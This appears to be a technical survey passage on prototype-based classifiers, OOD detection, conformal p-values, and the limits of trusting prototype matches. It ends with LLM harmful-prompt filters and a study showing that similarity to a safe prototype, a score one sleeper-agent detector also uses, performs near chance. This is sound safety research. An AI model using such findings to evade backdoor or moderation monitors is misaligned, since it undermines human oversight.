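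The same picture can also get different scores at different times, because the "unknown" prototypes depend on which pictures arrived recently. Nobody checks whether the stored pictures are unfamiliar. Even if every input were familiar, roughly 5% would fall below the initial threshold and enter the caches. Later pictures like them would then match an "unknown" prototype.

Wu and colleagues tested DynProto with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Its AUROC averaged 0.868 on near-OOD sets and 0.953 on far-OOD sets. LINe, a strong earlier method that relies on the network's most important neurons, averaged 0.791 and 0.950, so DynProto's advantage over LINe was almost entirely on near-OOD inputs. The highest softmax probability averaged 0.761 and 0.828.

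Most of the improvement comes from storing test pictures. With CLIP, a network trained on pictures and their captions, the simple detector had a near-OOD FPR95 of 85%. Comparing inputs with every stored embedding lowered the rate to 48%, and grouping the embeddings into prototypes lowered it to 44%. On far-OOD inputs, grouping the embeddings made almost no difference.

DynProto also has information that most of the other detectors in this comparison lack, because it processes many of the unfamiliar inputs before scoring the rest. Wu and colleagues varied how common those inputs were, using ImageNet as the familiar data and textures as the unfamiliar data. They compared DynProto with NegLabel, which uses a fixed list of words unrelated to the known classes instead of unknown prototypes.

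| Familiar pictures per OOD picture | DynProto, FPR95 | NegLabel, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 42% |
| 50 | 16% | 44% |
| 100 | 29% | 44% |
| 500 | 67% | 44% |

When familiar pictures outnumber OOD pictures 500 to one, a batch of 512 contains about one OOD picture. DynProto still divides the batch into two groups and stores the lower-scoring group, so many familiar pictures can end up in the caches. Wu and colleagues reduced the FPR95 from 67% to 39% by adding images of random noise to the test data, which lowered the threshold and kept more familiar pictures out of the caches.

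## Whether low similarity predicts wrong answers, and where to set the threshold

OOD benchmarks reward a detector for spotting inputs from another source. People who rely on a classifier usually want to know whether its label is wrong, which is a different question. Four pictures show how the answers can differ in the two-number pet classifier, using the radial basis function with $\sigma = 2$:

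| Picture | Embedding | Closest prototype | Maximum similarity | In-distribution? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cat | (4, 2) | Cat | 0.88 | Yes | Right |
| Cat with folded ears | (2, 4) | Dog | 0.88 | Yes | Wrong |
| Very noisy photo of a cat | (8, −2) | Cat | 0.04 | No | Right |
| Airplane | (8, 7) | Cat | 0.0015 | No | Wrong |

A threshold of 0.5 sorts these pictures perfectly by origin. But it accepts one wrong label and rejects one right one, so it does no better than a coin toss at catching errors. (The noisy photo counts as OOD only if covariate shift does.)

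In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) describe a network that labeled 93.7% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly but called a frog in one of them a ship. When they brightened the pictures, accuracy fell to 80.4% at the mildest setting and 37.9% at the strongest, though the network still recognized one of the cats at the strongest setting. They argue that nobody can say at which setting the pictures become out-of-distribution, but anyone with the true labels can check whether a prediction is wrong.

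They also simulated a perfect OOD detector on 27 OOD sets and two networks. When the OOD inputs belonged to new classes, every rejection was justified, because the network had no correct label to give. But in most of these tests the detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors, and the errors it missed were all on ordinary pictures. When the OOD inputs were blurred, brightened or pixelated pictures from known classes, the detector missed a larger share of the errors and also rejected many pictures that the network had labeled correctly.

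### DUQ's rejection curves

Van Amersfoort and colleagues tested DUQ on both kinds of failure at once by mixing the FashionMNIST and MNIST test sets. They had trained DUQ only on FashionMNIST's clothing images, so they counted every prediction on an MNIST digit as wrong. They removed the inputs least similar to their nearest prototype and measured accuracy on the rest, then repeated this with larger removals to plot a rejection curve.

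DUQ had a better curve than an ensemble of softmax networks, even though the ensemble classified clothing slightly more accurately (93.6% against 92.4%). The two performed about equally on a mix of CIFAR-10 and house numbers.

However, these curves show little about errors on familiar inputs. The second mix contains about 26,000 house numbers and 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures. DUQ mislabels roughly 680 of the CIFAR-10 pictures, so house numbers account for more than 97% of the wrong answers. A score that flagged every house number but ranked the CIFAR-10 pictures at random would still produce a good curve. The comparison also leaves out a single softmax network, the alternative that needs the least compute.

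Results from DUQ are more encouraging. For CIFAR-10, van Amersfoort and colleagues chose the weight of the gradient penalty by how well similarity separated correct from incorrect predictions on held-out CIFAR-10 pictures. The same weight gave strong OOD detection. Detecting wrong predictions and detecting OOD inputs thus seem related in DUQ, and developers can tune it without OOD examples.

### Distance against softmax confidence

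In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) compared scores by how well they identify wrong predictions. They used the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which averages the error rate among accepted predictions over every possible cutoff. Suppose a classifier makes four predictions, one of them wrong, and a score ranks them from most to least trusted. If the wrong one is ranked last, the error rates among the top one, two, three and four predictions are 0, 0, 0 and 1/4, which average about 6%. If it is ranked third, the error rates are 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/4, which average about 15%.

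The table gives their results for a vision transformer on CIFAR-100, converted to percentages. Lower is better.

| Test pictures | Highest softmax probability | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| Corrupted, for example by noise | 6.9% | 8.3% |
| Unseen subtypes of known classes | 7.0% | 15.8% |
| New classes, from CIFAR-10 | 23.8% | 21.9% |
| New classes, from TinyImageNet | 25.5% | 22.2% |
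| House numbers | 45.6% | 47.0% |

Jaeger and colleagues found that softmax confidence beat Mahalanobis distance on ordinary pictures from all six of their datasets and under every covariate shift. Distance did better mainly on new classes, in tests that excluded errors on familiar pictures. No method they tried beat the softmax baselines across the whole range of failures.

A likely reason is that most errors on familiar pictures confuse two known classes, and maximum similarity ignores the runner-up.

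Some earlier comparisons may have understated how well softmax detects errors. Standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds many high probabilities to exactly 1, so they can no longer be ranked. For the CIFAR-10 transformer, this rounding lowered softmax's AUROC from 0.949 to 0.859. Jaeger and colleagues avoided the problem by using 64-bit numbers.

Later studies reached the same conclusion about errors on familiar inputs. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* compares 22 scores, including CTM, a pure prototype score. CTM is the highest cosine similarity between an input and any class mean (*Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, 2026). Scores based on softmax probabilities were best at catching misclassified familiar pictures, for both convolutional networks and vision transformers. With convolutional networks,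 CTM was among the best scores when the OOD pictures differed moderately or greatly from the training data. With transformers, scores based on reconstruction error did better on those pictures. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) similarly describes scores like the Mahalanobis distance as targeting OOD inputs more than misclassification.

### Using both scores

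Since the two scores catch different failures, a system can require an input to pass a threshold on each. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* tests this on mixtures of familiar and OOD pictures, counting every accepted OOD picture as an error. The table again gives AURC as a percentage. The mixtures contain different proportions of OOD pictures, so figures can be compared only within a column.

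| Score | CIFAR-100, near-OOD | CIFAR-100, far-OOD | ImageNet, near-OOD | ImageNet, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 20.3% | 36.8% | 24.1% | 9.8% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 34.0% | 46.5% | 25.2% | 9.9% |
| Nearest neighbors | 22.1% | 34.7% | 26.1% | 10.3% |
| Softmax and Mahalanobis | 20.2% | 35.5% | 22.6% | 7.7% |
| Softmax and nearest neighbors | 19.7% | 33.5% | 22.9% | 7.9% |

Used alone, softmax beat Mahalanobis distance in all four settings and nearest neighbors in three. Adding a distance score to softmax helped most with pictures far outside the training distribution.

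The figures for the pairs are optimistic because they use the pair of thresholds that works best on the test data at each level of acceptance, so two thresholds can never do worse than one. A fairer experiment in the same paper used a mix of CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 to choose the thresholds, then applied them to CIFAR-100 and handwritten digits. It paired softmax with ReAct, which clips unusually high feature values before computing a score. The experiment measured F1, which combines the share of accepted labels that are correct with the share of familiar inputs that get an accepted, correct label.

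Using both thresholds gave an F1 of 26.0 out of 100, compared with 24.4 for softmax alone and 24.9 for ReAct alone. Thresholds chosen on the digits would have reached 31.9. The best softmax threshold fell from 0.93 to 0.37, so thresholds tuned on one kind of OOD input transferred poorly to another.

### Choosing a threshold from familiar data

The threshold is usually set to accept 95% of familiar inputs, which requires no OOD examples, but those inputs should be ones the network did not train on. Training pulls the training pictures toward their prototypes, so a threshold that accepts 95% of them would probably reject more than 5% of new pictures of the same kind.

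As is typical, *Prototype Fusion* (2026) uses a single threshold for all classes, which can treat classes unequally. Suppose a held-out set is half cats, with similarities spread evenly from 0.8 to 1, and half dogs, with similarities spread evenly from 0.4 to 1. A single threshold of 0.46 accepts 95% of the set, but it rejects a tenth of the dogs and none of the cats. It also accepts an animal with a similarity of 0.5 to the cat prototype, although no cat in the set scored below 0.8. Separate thresholds of 0.81 for cats and 0.43 for dogs accept 95% of each class and reject that animal.

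PIP-Net's OOD tests and the wildlife system described earlier both used a separate limit for each class. The drawback is that every class needs enough held-out pictures. With 20 pictures of a class, a single odd one determines the 5% limit.

Training examples that the network misclassifies can also loosen the limit for rejecting inputs. Guérin and colleagues studied a detector that draws a box around each class's training features and rejects inputs outside it. Their CIFAR-10 network misclassified only 127 of its 50,000 training images, but these often lay far from the rest of their class and stretched the boxes. Across all their tests, leaving out misclassified training images raised the share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, while the share of rejections that were justified barely changed. The researchers expect that leaving out these images would also help when choosing thresholds.

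Another option is to set the threshold to limit the error rate instead. Jaeger and colleagues tried a method that accepts as many inputs as possible while keeping the error rate on accepted inputs below a chosen limit with high probability. They set the limit at 15% for a CIFAR-100 classifier with a learned confidence score. The guarantee held on ordinary test images but began to fail when they corrupted the images.

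### Conformal p-values

A raw similarity of 0.70 means little without knowing how familiar inputs usually score. A conformal p-value supplies that comparison. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, compute it from $n$ held-out familiar inputs, called the calibration set:

$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s(x_i) \le s(x)\}}{n + 1}$$

Here $s$ is the score, such as maximum similarity, and $\#$ is the number of calibration inputs that score no higher than the new one. Suppose the 20 pet photos from the first section form the calibration set. The fox scored 0.70, and three photos scored lower, so its p-value is 4/21, or 0.19. The airplane scored below all 20, so its p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. The wolf's p-value is 11/21, or 0.52.

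If a new input comes from the same source as the calibration set, the chance that its p-value is $t$ or less is at most $t$. Rejecting inputs with p-values of 0.05 or less therefore rejects at most 5% of such inputs on average, for any network and score. *Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition* (2025) gives a formula that shows this bound is tight. With 20 calibration photos, the rate is between 4.8% and 5% if ties are impossible.

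The guarantee holds only on average over all the calibration sets that a developer might have drawn. A developer has only one of these sets, and an unlucky one can cause too many rejections for as long as the system uses it. Bates and colleagues propose adjusted p-values that are valid for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 90%, but the adjustment can make outliers harder to detect.

The guarantee does not limit how many OOD inputs get high p-values, and the wolf's p-value of 0.52 does not mean there is a 52% chance that the wolf is a pet. If a new camera changes how familiar animals look, the limit on false rejections is no longer guaranteed either. A high p-value also does not show that a label is right. The cat with folded ears has a p-value of 0.62, but the classifier labels it "dog".

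### Deep k-Nearest Neighbors

Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, apply the same idea to each possible label. Their method, DkNN, examines every layer of a trained network, not only the final embedding:

1. At each layer, find the $k$ training examples whose values are most similar to the new input's, by cosine similarity. They use $k = 75$.
2. For each candidate label, count the neighbors, over all layers, that have a different label. This count is the label's nonconformity.
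3. Do the same for each example in a calibration set, using its true label. They use 750 or 850 examples.
4. Give each candidate label a p-value, the share of calibration examples with a nonconformity at least as high.
5. Predict the label with the highest p-value and report that p-value as the prediction's credibility.

Suppose a network has three layers and $k$ is 5, so each input has 15 neighbors. A new picture has 11 cat neighbors and 4 dog neighbors, so the nonconformity is 4 for "cat" and 11 for "dog". If three of 20 calibration photos have a nonconformity of 4 or more and none reaches 11, the p-values are 0.15 and 0. DkNN predicts "cat" with a credibility of 0.15. It separately reports a "confidence" of 1 minus the second-highest p-value. The confidence here is 1, even though the picture fits "cat" poorly, because it fits "dog" even less.

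DkNN computes its p-values without adding 1 to the numerator and denominator, as the formula from Bates and colleagues does, so the exact guarantee does not apply. With 750 calibration examples, though, the difference is tiny.

On rotated pictures and pictures from new classes, average credibility was below 10%, while the ordinary network's softmax confidence was between 20% and 50%. These numbers are not directly comparable, because softmax confidence was above 80% for most familiar pictures, while credibility varied widely among them, especially for house numbers. A threshold that rejects most out-of-distribution inputs may therefore also reject a fair number of familiar ones.

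DkNN also differs from a measure of similarity because it counts the neighbors' labels and ignores their distances. If all 15 of the airplane's nearest neighbors were cats, the airplane would have a nonconformity of 0 for "cat" and a credibility of 1, however distant those cats were.

*Detecting OODs as datapoints with High Uncertainty* (Kaur, Jha and colleagues, 2021) shows this with three clusters of OOD points around the two-moons dataset. Disagreement among the neighbors' labels, measured only in the last layer before the output, detected just the cluster whose neighbors came from both classes. The Mahalanobis distance from the training data as a whole detected only the cluster furthest away. A combination of four detectors, including these two, caught 99.55% of the OOD points at a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar ones. Examining many layers may help DkNN in practice, since a strange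 input's neighbors could disagree in an early layer even if they agree in the last.

### When unfamiliar inputs are rare

Benchmarks often contain thousands of OOD pictures, but a deployed classifier may see few. Suppose 1% of 10,000 inputs are OOD, and the threshold accepts 95% of familiar inputs and 12.9% of OOD inputs, the rate at which PIP-Net's pet classifier accepted birds. The detector then flags 495 of the 9,900 familiar inputs and about 87 of the 100 OOD inputs, so only about 15% of the 582 flagged inputs are OOD.

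The same detector looks very different if OOD inputs are rarer or more common:

| Share of inputs that are OOD | Familiar inputs flagged | OOD inputs flagged | Share of flags that are OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 500 | 9 | 2% |
| 1% | 495 | 87 | 15% |
| 10% | 450 | 871 | 66% |

AUROC and FPR95 are the same in all three rows, because neither depends on how common OOD inputs are.

Bates and colleagues recommend controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged inputs that are really familiar, when each flag leads to costly work such as reviewing a suspicious payment. In the 1% example, that share is 85%. To keep the rate at or below a chosen limit $\alpha$, the standard Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the $m$ p-values from lowest to highest, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th value is at most $k\alpha/m$, and flags the first $k$ inputs. *Theoretical Foundations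 of Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out that conformal p-values depend on one another because they share a calibration set, but Bates and colleagues proved that the procedure still controls the rate on average.

But the test is much stricter. To flag 87 of 10,000 inputs with $\alpha$ at 10%, all 87 need p-values of 0.00087 or less. The calibration set must have at least about 1,150 inputs for any p-value to be that low. Even then, an OOD input must score below nearly all the calibration inputs to be flagged, and a wolf would not.

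### The cost of abstaining

The 15% figure counts every flag on a familiar input as a false alarm, but the classifier would have mislabeled some of those inputs. Suppose it would mislabel 99 of the 495 flagged familiar inputs and 282 of the 9,405 it accepts. A higher error rate among flagged inputs is plausible, since a prototype network in the earlier test on Japanese characters made far more errors on characters with large distances. The flags would then stop 186 wrong labels, 87 on OOD inputs and 99 on familiar ones, so 32% of the flags would be useful.

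The 582 rejections also withhold 396 correct labels. If all rejections are equally bad, abstaining on all 582 inputs is worthwhile only if a rejection is less than 32% as bad as a wrong label. Counting only OOD inputs as avoided errors would lower that limit to 15% and understate the benefit of abstaining. The system would still accept 295 wrong labels, only 13 of them on OOD inputs. Better OOD detection could remove at most those 13, so adding softmax confidence, which catches more errors on familiar inputs, would probably help more.

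Guérin and colleagues describe rejected correct labels as a loss of availability, meaning the system's readiness to give a correct answer when someone needs it. How much this loss matters depends on how the classifier is used. A photo archive can leave a picture unlabeled, but a drone that needs to land cannot reject every landing site.

If a person reviews the flagged inputs, the threshold also has to suit how many they can review. A team with time for 200 reviews per 10,000 inputs could set the threshold so that 2% of inputs fall below it, or review the least similar inputs first. Papernot and Frosst, in *How to know when machine learning does not know*, suggest showing a doctor the training records behind a diagnosis, so that the doctor neither trusts it blindly nor ignores it. They also suggest collecting and labeling more data like the poorly supported inputs, which could reduce future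 rejections.

A system with hierarchical prototypes, such as HPnet, can fall back on a coarser label, but only if the input matches a broad category. The pet classifier could call a fox an "animal" if it had prototypes for animals in general, but it would have no coarser label for the airplane.

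## What high similarity to a prototype does and does not show

The argument for abstaining is that a label needs a match to support it, but a label with a match can still be wrong. The cat with folded ears had a similarity of 0.88 to the dog prototype, and the wolf had a maximum similarity of 0.86. A threshold of 0.60 would accept both, although both labels are wrong.

A high similarity score establishes only that two vectors are close. Anyone reassured by it also assumes that the input and the prototype share a feature, that it is the feature a person would notice, and that it is good evidence for the class. These assumptions can be wrong, as with the dogs in Li and colleagues' study, which would have matched cat prototypes closely.

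When prototypes stand for parts, one strong match doesn't even determine which label the classifier gives. In the small version of PIP-Net described earlier, a picture with presence scores of 0.9 for both the pointed ear and the drooping ear gets 3.6 for "cat" and 4.5 for "dog". The classifier therefore answers "dog", but someone who saw only the pointed-ear match would expect "cat". *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (2025) uses a counter-example with two species of penguin to argue that explanations based on prototype matches need formal guarantees.

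### Why people trust a match

Recognizing a familiar part is quicker and more intuitive than weighing a list of numbers. *Overlooked and Underutilized* (2026) therefore recommends explaining predictions with prototypes, so that users can save their slower, critical thinking for anomalies. But a wrong prediction with a plausible match may contain no visible anomaly.

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested how well people catch such errors. Fifty participants saw ProtoPNet's matches for pictures of birds and judged whether each prediction was right. The species names were hidden so that participants had to rely on the matches. They believed 73.2% of the correct predictions, but also 53.6% of the wrong ones.

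At these rates, if a classifier is right 80% of the time, it is right about 85% of the time when people believe its prediction, so their belief adds little information. In a second test, which used only pictures that ProtoPNet had classified correctly, participants saw the matches for four candidate species and had to pick the correct one. They succeeded 54.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

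Kim and colleagues attribute the results to confirmation bias. Their study shows that people are poor at using matches to spot errors, but it had no comparison group without explanations, so it doesn't establish that matches make people more trusting. ProtoPNet's matches still did slightly better than two kinds of heatmap, which highlight the important regions of a picture. Participants believed 57.6% of the wrong predictions with one kind of heatmap and 67.2% with the other.

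*Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested prototypes against no explanation, using two groups of 25 people and an agent that plays a car-racing game. The prototypes helped people anticipate the agent's failures without raising their reported confidence. Prototypes may therefore be more useful for learning how a system behaves than for checking a single answer.

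### Looking alike and being close in feature space

Training favors embeddings that separate the classes, whether or not patches with nearby embeddings look alike. Two patches can have nearby embeddings because they share a color, texture or background that people would ignore. Kim and colleagues asked participants to rate how similar the matched patches were. The correlation between people's ratings and the model's scores was 0.06 for ProtoTree, a relative of ProtoPNet that arranges its prototypes in a decision tree. For ProtoPNet, it was negative but not statistically significant.

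In *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023) criticized that study for asking people to rate vague qualities on a fine scale. They asked annotators simpler questions about six classifiers, using pictures of birds, cars, cats and dogs. The table gives the results for four of the classifiers.

| Classifier | Prototypes that people found acceptable | Matches that people found conceptually close | Model's answers that people predicted |
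|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 66% | 40% | 96% |
| TesNet | 95% | 43% | 93% |
| ProtoTree | 90% | 35% | – |
| ProtoPool | 61% | 32% | 49% |

Even for TesNet, whose prototypes nearly always made sense on their own, people found fewer than half of the matches close. The matches they judged were the ones that mattered most to the model's label. Two studies with different designs thus found the same gap between people's judgments of similarity and the model's similarity scores.

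People's high accuracy in predicting the model's answers does not contradict this. Each match came with a class number and a relative confidence, so people could predict the answer by tallying these numbers, even if none of the patches looked alike to them. Davoodi and colleagues also left out pictures for which the model needed more than its ten strongest matches.

### "Sun or dog" and the purity of prototypes

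Nauta and colleagues suspect that the gap comes mainly from training on the assumption that pictures of the same class have the same prototypes. In their example, clip art pictures belong to one class if they contain a sun or a dog, and to the other if they contain neither. A network could classify these pictures with a single prototype that responds to both suns and dogs. A picture of a dog might then closely match a patch that shows the sun, and the network would label the picture correctly even though a reader could wrongly conclude from the match that it contains a sun.

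PIP-Net's first training stage uses no class labels, partly to avoid such mixtures. To test whether this works, Nauta and colleagues measured the purity of each prototype on pictures of birds. They took the ten pictures that matched a prototype most strongly and calculated how often the matched patches contained the same body part, such as an eye or a wing. If eight of the ten patches show a wing, the prototype's purity is about 0.8.

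| Classifier | Underlying network | Number of prototypes | Average purity on test pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | ResNet | 202 | 0.14 |
| ProtoPool | ResNet | 202 | 0.36 |
| ProtoPNet | ResNet | 2,000 | 0.46 |
| PIP-Net | ResNet | 731 | 0.65 |
| PIP-Net | ConvNeXt | 495 | 0.93 |

ProtoPNet's purity score fits poorly with the original claim by Chen and colleagues that a prototype's nearest patches generally all show the same concept. PIP-Net's prototypes are much purer, but the fairest comparison is with both methods using ResNet, where PIP-Net scores 0.65 and ProtoPNet 0.46. Switching PIP-Net from ResNet to ConvNeXt raised its purity by more than the gap between those two scores. Among the older models, those with few prototypes tended to have lower purity, as we would expect from the sun-or-dog example.

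Purity describes only a prototype's strongest matches on familiar kinds of pictures. A prototype that always picks out wings on birds would have perfect purity but might still respond strongly to a car door. Purity also requires pictures with labeled parts, which are scarce. Of the five benchmarks in *OPAL* (2026), only the same set of birds could be used to check whether each prototype kept to one part. *Engram Memory Network* (2026) instead uses two automatic measures of visual similarity, because collecting human judgments was not feasible.

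Models with high purity still learn some unclear prototypes. In *Personalized Interpretability*, Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues (2025) let people inspect prototypes from PIP-Net with ConvNeXt and split any that mixed two concepts, such as a bird's head and its wing. The 54 participants judged 92% of the bird prototypes, 86% of the car prototypes and 71% of the pet prototypes they saw to be inconsistent. An automatic search had selected the ten most suspect prototypes from each dataset, so these rates are not typical.

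Even so, the ten bird prototypes had an average purity of 0.84 before splitting, which shows that a prototype can score well on purity and still look muddled to most people. Participants agreed on how to sort the patches 89% of the time for birds but only 50% for pets, so there may be no single human standard of similarity for a network to meet.

### Matches that mislead

In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) tested whether ProtoPNet rates two patches as similar exactly when a person would. They found that it sometimes gave high similarity to patches that look different to people, and low similarity to patches that look alike. In one example, an imperceptible change to a picture made a prototype of a bird's head match the bird's stomach, with a higher similarity score than the head had received before the change. The predicted label stayed correct,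 so neither the label nor the score revealed the bad match.

The other failure occurred without deliberate tampering with the test pictures. Hoffmann and colleagues trained ProtoPNet on JPEG-compressed pictures of half of the bird species and ordinary pictures of the rest. Test pictures of the species trained with compression matched their prototypes strongly when they were compressed too. The similarity dropped sharply when the test pictures were not compressed, although the two versions looked almost the same to people.

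The network had evidently learned to use traces of the compression, but the explanation showed only part of the bird. Something similar could happen in medicine if pictures of one disease came mostly from one scanner. High similarity might then reflect the scanner more than the disease, and a change of scanner would lower it. Hoffmann and colleagues found that training on altered pictures made the matches more robust but reduced accuracy somewhat.

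In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) altered ProtoViT, a recent prototype classifier for 200 bird species, so that all its prototypes came from pictures of cars. One altered version was 85.7% accurate, compared with 87.2% for the same network with bird prototypes. Accuracy fell further in the smallest network, from 84.5% to 77.8%. One altered model recognized a least auklet mainly because the bird's eye resembled a car's headlight, with a similarity of 3.23 out of 4.

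Prototypes of cars can be used to classify birds because the final layer only needs a pattern of similarities that differs between species. Similarly, someone can locate a house from its distances to enough landmarks, whatever the landmarks are. High accuracy therefore doesn't show that the prototypes represent meaningful parts of a bird, and high similarity to a prototype doesn't show that the input is the same kind of thing as the prototype.

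Baniecki and Biecek conclude that prototype networks are "at most explainable, but uninterpretable". This conclusion is stronger than the experiment supports, because the experiment required full access to the model and a deliberate change to it. In ordinary training, ProtoViT's prototypes come from pictures of the right species. The experiment shows that the design allows meaningless matches, but it doesn't measure how often they occur without tampering.

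They also tampered with PIP-Net models that classify skin lesions and bone X-rays. When a small mark appeared in a corner of the image, the altered models changed their prediction in 75% to 91% of cases. The matches they displayed could stay almost the same, so a doctor who checked them could have found nothing wrong.

Baniecki and Biecek also tested untampered models and could not reproduce PIP-Net's success at rejecting unfamiliar pictures. Their medical models accepted about 65% of bird pictures as in-distribution, and none abstained as intended. Nauta and colleagues had reported acceptance rates between 0.9% and 12.9%, but for models trained on pets, birds and cars. The medical models had only two classes each and very different training pictures, so both results can be right. The results show that PIP-Net's ability to abstain doesn't automatically transfer to a new task, and that a bird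 picture can match a skin-lesion classifier's prototypes well enough to be accepted.

### Safe and harmful prototypes for language models

Prototypes can also classify text. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, turns a user's request (the prompt) into a series of internal vectors before it writes a reply. Chrabąszcz, Szatkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes*, use these vectors to detect harmful prompts. Their filter, MLPM, works as follows:

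1. Run labeled safe and harmful prompts through the language model, and record the vector for the last word or word fragment at each layer.
2. At each layer, average the vectors of the safe prompts into one prototype and those of the harmful prompts into another. Compute one covariance matrix for both.
3. For a new prompt, measure the Mahalanobis distance to both prototypes at each layer, and turn the two distances into a probability that the prompt is harmful.
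4. Combine the layers' probabilities in a weighted sum. Training sets many of the weights to zero, so only the more useful layers count.

The language model computes these vectors anyway, so the filter adds less than 0.001% to the computation needed to process a prompt. Chrabąszcz and colleagues tested it on eight sets of prompts and measured F1, which combines the share of flagged prompts that are harmful with the share of harmful prompts that the filter flags. With the language model OLMo2-7B, MLPM averaged 90.2 out of 100. WildGuard, the best of five separate moderation models, averaged 88.9. With three other language models, MLPM scored between 86.0 and 88.3.

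For Llama, using only the last layer, switching from Euclidean to Mahalanobis distance raised F1 from 77.2 to 86.3, and adding more layers raised it to 88.3. The filter was also competitive with as few as 1,000 training prompts. Its performance varied between test sets. With OLMo2-7B, it scored 100 on one set of simple safety tests but 76.5 on ToxicChat.

The filter's probability doesn't show whether a prompt is far from both prototypes. If the two classes are equally common, the standard Gaussian calculation applies softmax to minus half the squared distance from each prototype. As in the earlier three-prototype example, only the difference between the squared distances affects the result. A prompt with squared distances of 2 from the safe prototype and 8 from the harmful one has a 5% probability of being harmful. So does a prompt with squared distances of 402 and 408. Combining layers can't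 recover how far the prompt is from both, because each layer contributes only its probability.

Every prompt is presumably either safe or harmful under a given policy, so one of the filter's two labels is always right, unlike when the pet classifier sees an airplane. But the normalization hides how little evidence the filter may have for choosing between the labels, for example when a prompt is in a language missing from its training data.

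Chrabąszcz and colleagues tested the filter on datasets it had not trained on, where it did better than two other methods that use a language model's internal vectors. Those tests show that it often sorts unfamiliar prompts correctly, but they don't show whether it can detect that a prompt is unfamiliar. Checking the smaller of the two distances before normalizing would take little extra computation, since the filter already computes both.

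### What similarity to a safe prototype tracks

Using only a safe prototype would preserve the absolute distance and require no harmful examples. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction*, tested this idea on language models' responses rather than on users' prompts. Kadadekar scored each response by the cosine similarity between its embedding and the average embedding of safe responses. A recent detector for "sleeper agents", models that misbehave when they receive a hidden cue, uses the same score.

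Safe and unsafe responses often differ in topic, which could make any score look better than it is. Kadadekar controlled for this in BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF, two datasets with human labels, by comparing safe and unsafe responses to the same prompts. The third dataset, Aegis, had no such control, and a jury of language models labeled it. The table gives the AUROC, which here is the chance that a random safe response scores higher than a random unsafe one. The ranges cover four ways of computing embeddings.

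| Score | BeaverTails | PKU-SafeRLHF | Aegis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the safe prototype | 0.509–0.545 | 0.457–0.501 | 0.358–0.405 |
| Length of the response | 0.529 | 0.595 | 0.554 |
| Twelve features of style, such as punctuation | 0.561 | 0.640 | 0.615 |
| Safe average minus unsafe average | 0.588–0.622 | 0.668–0.738 | 0.754–0.793 |

On the three human-labeled datasets, similarity to the safe prototype distinguished safe from unsafe responses about as well as guessing, and worse than simple style features did. On Aegis, unsafe responses tended to be more similar to the safe prototype than safe responses were. The embeddings did contain information about safety, since a response's position along the line from the unsafe average to the safe average was a better predictor every time.

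Kadadekar's explanation is that an average marks a location, and closeness to it can depend on things that safe and unsafe responses share, such as their topic. Let $\mu_s$ and $\mu_u$ be the average embeddings of safe and unsafe responses. The average score of safe responses exceeds that of unsafe ones by

$$\Delta = \frac{\lVert \mu_s \rVert^2 - \mu_u \cdot \mu_s}{\lVert \mu_s \rVert},$$

which can be negative. Suppose the first entry of an embedding reflects the topic and the second reflects safety, with $\mu_s = (0.70, 0.10)$ and $\mu_u = (0.80, -0.05)$. The safe responses have an average similarity of 0.71 to the safe prototype, and the unsafe ones have 0.78, because they are more strongly about the shared topic. In the real data, the two averages pointed in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity between 0.825 and 0.999. No number of safe examples can reveal the sign of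 $\Delta$, since it also depends on $\mu_u$.

Between 80 and 634 labeled unsafe responses were enough to recover most of the benefit of comparing the two averages. But the comparison would still make a poor filter. On PKU-SafeRLHF, with one type of embedding and a threshold meant to let through 5% of unsafe responses, it accepted only 17% of safe ones. Using only similarity to the safe prototype, the filter accepted 6% of safe responses.

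The negative result applies only to cosine similarity to a single average. It doesn't apply to methods that model the spread of the safe data, or to MLPM, which compares each prompt with both a safe and a harmful prototype. MLPM's comparison shows which prototype a prompt is closer to, but not how close it is to either. Using a safe prototype alone does measure how close the prompt is to it, but can't show whether that closeness is related to safety.
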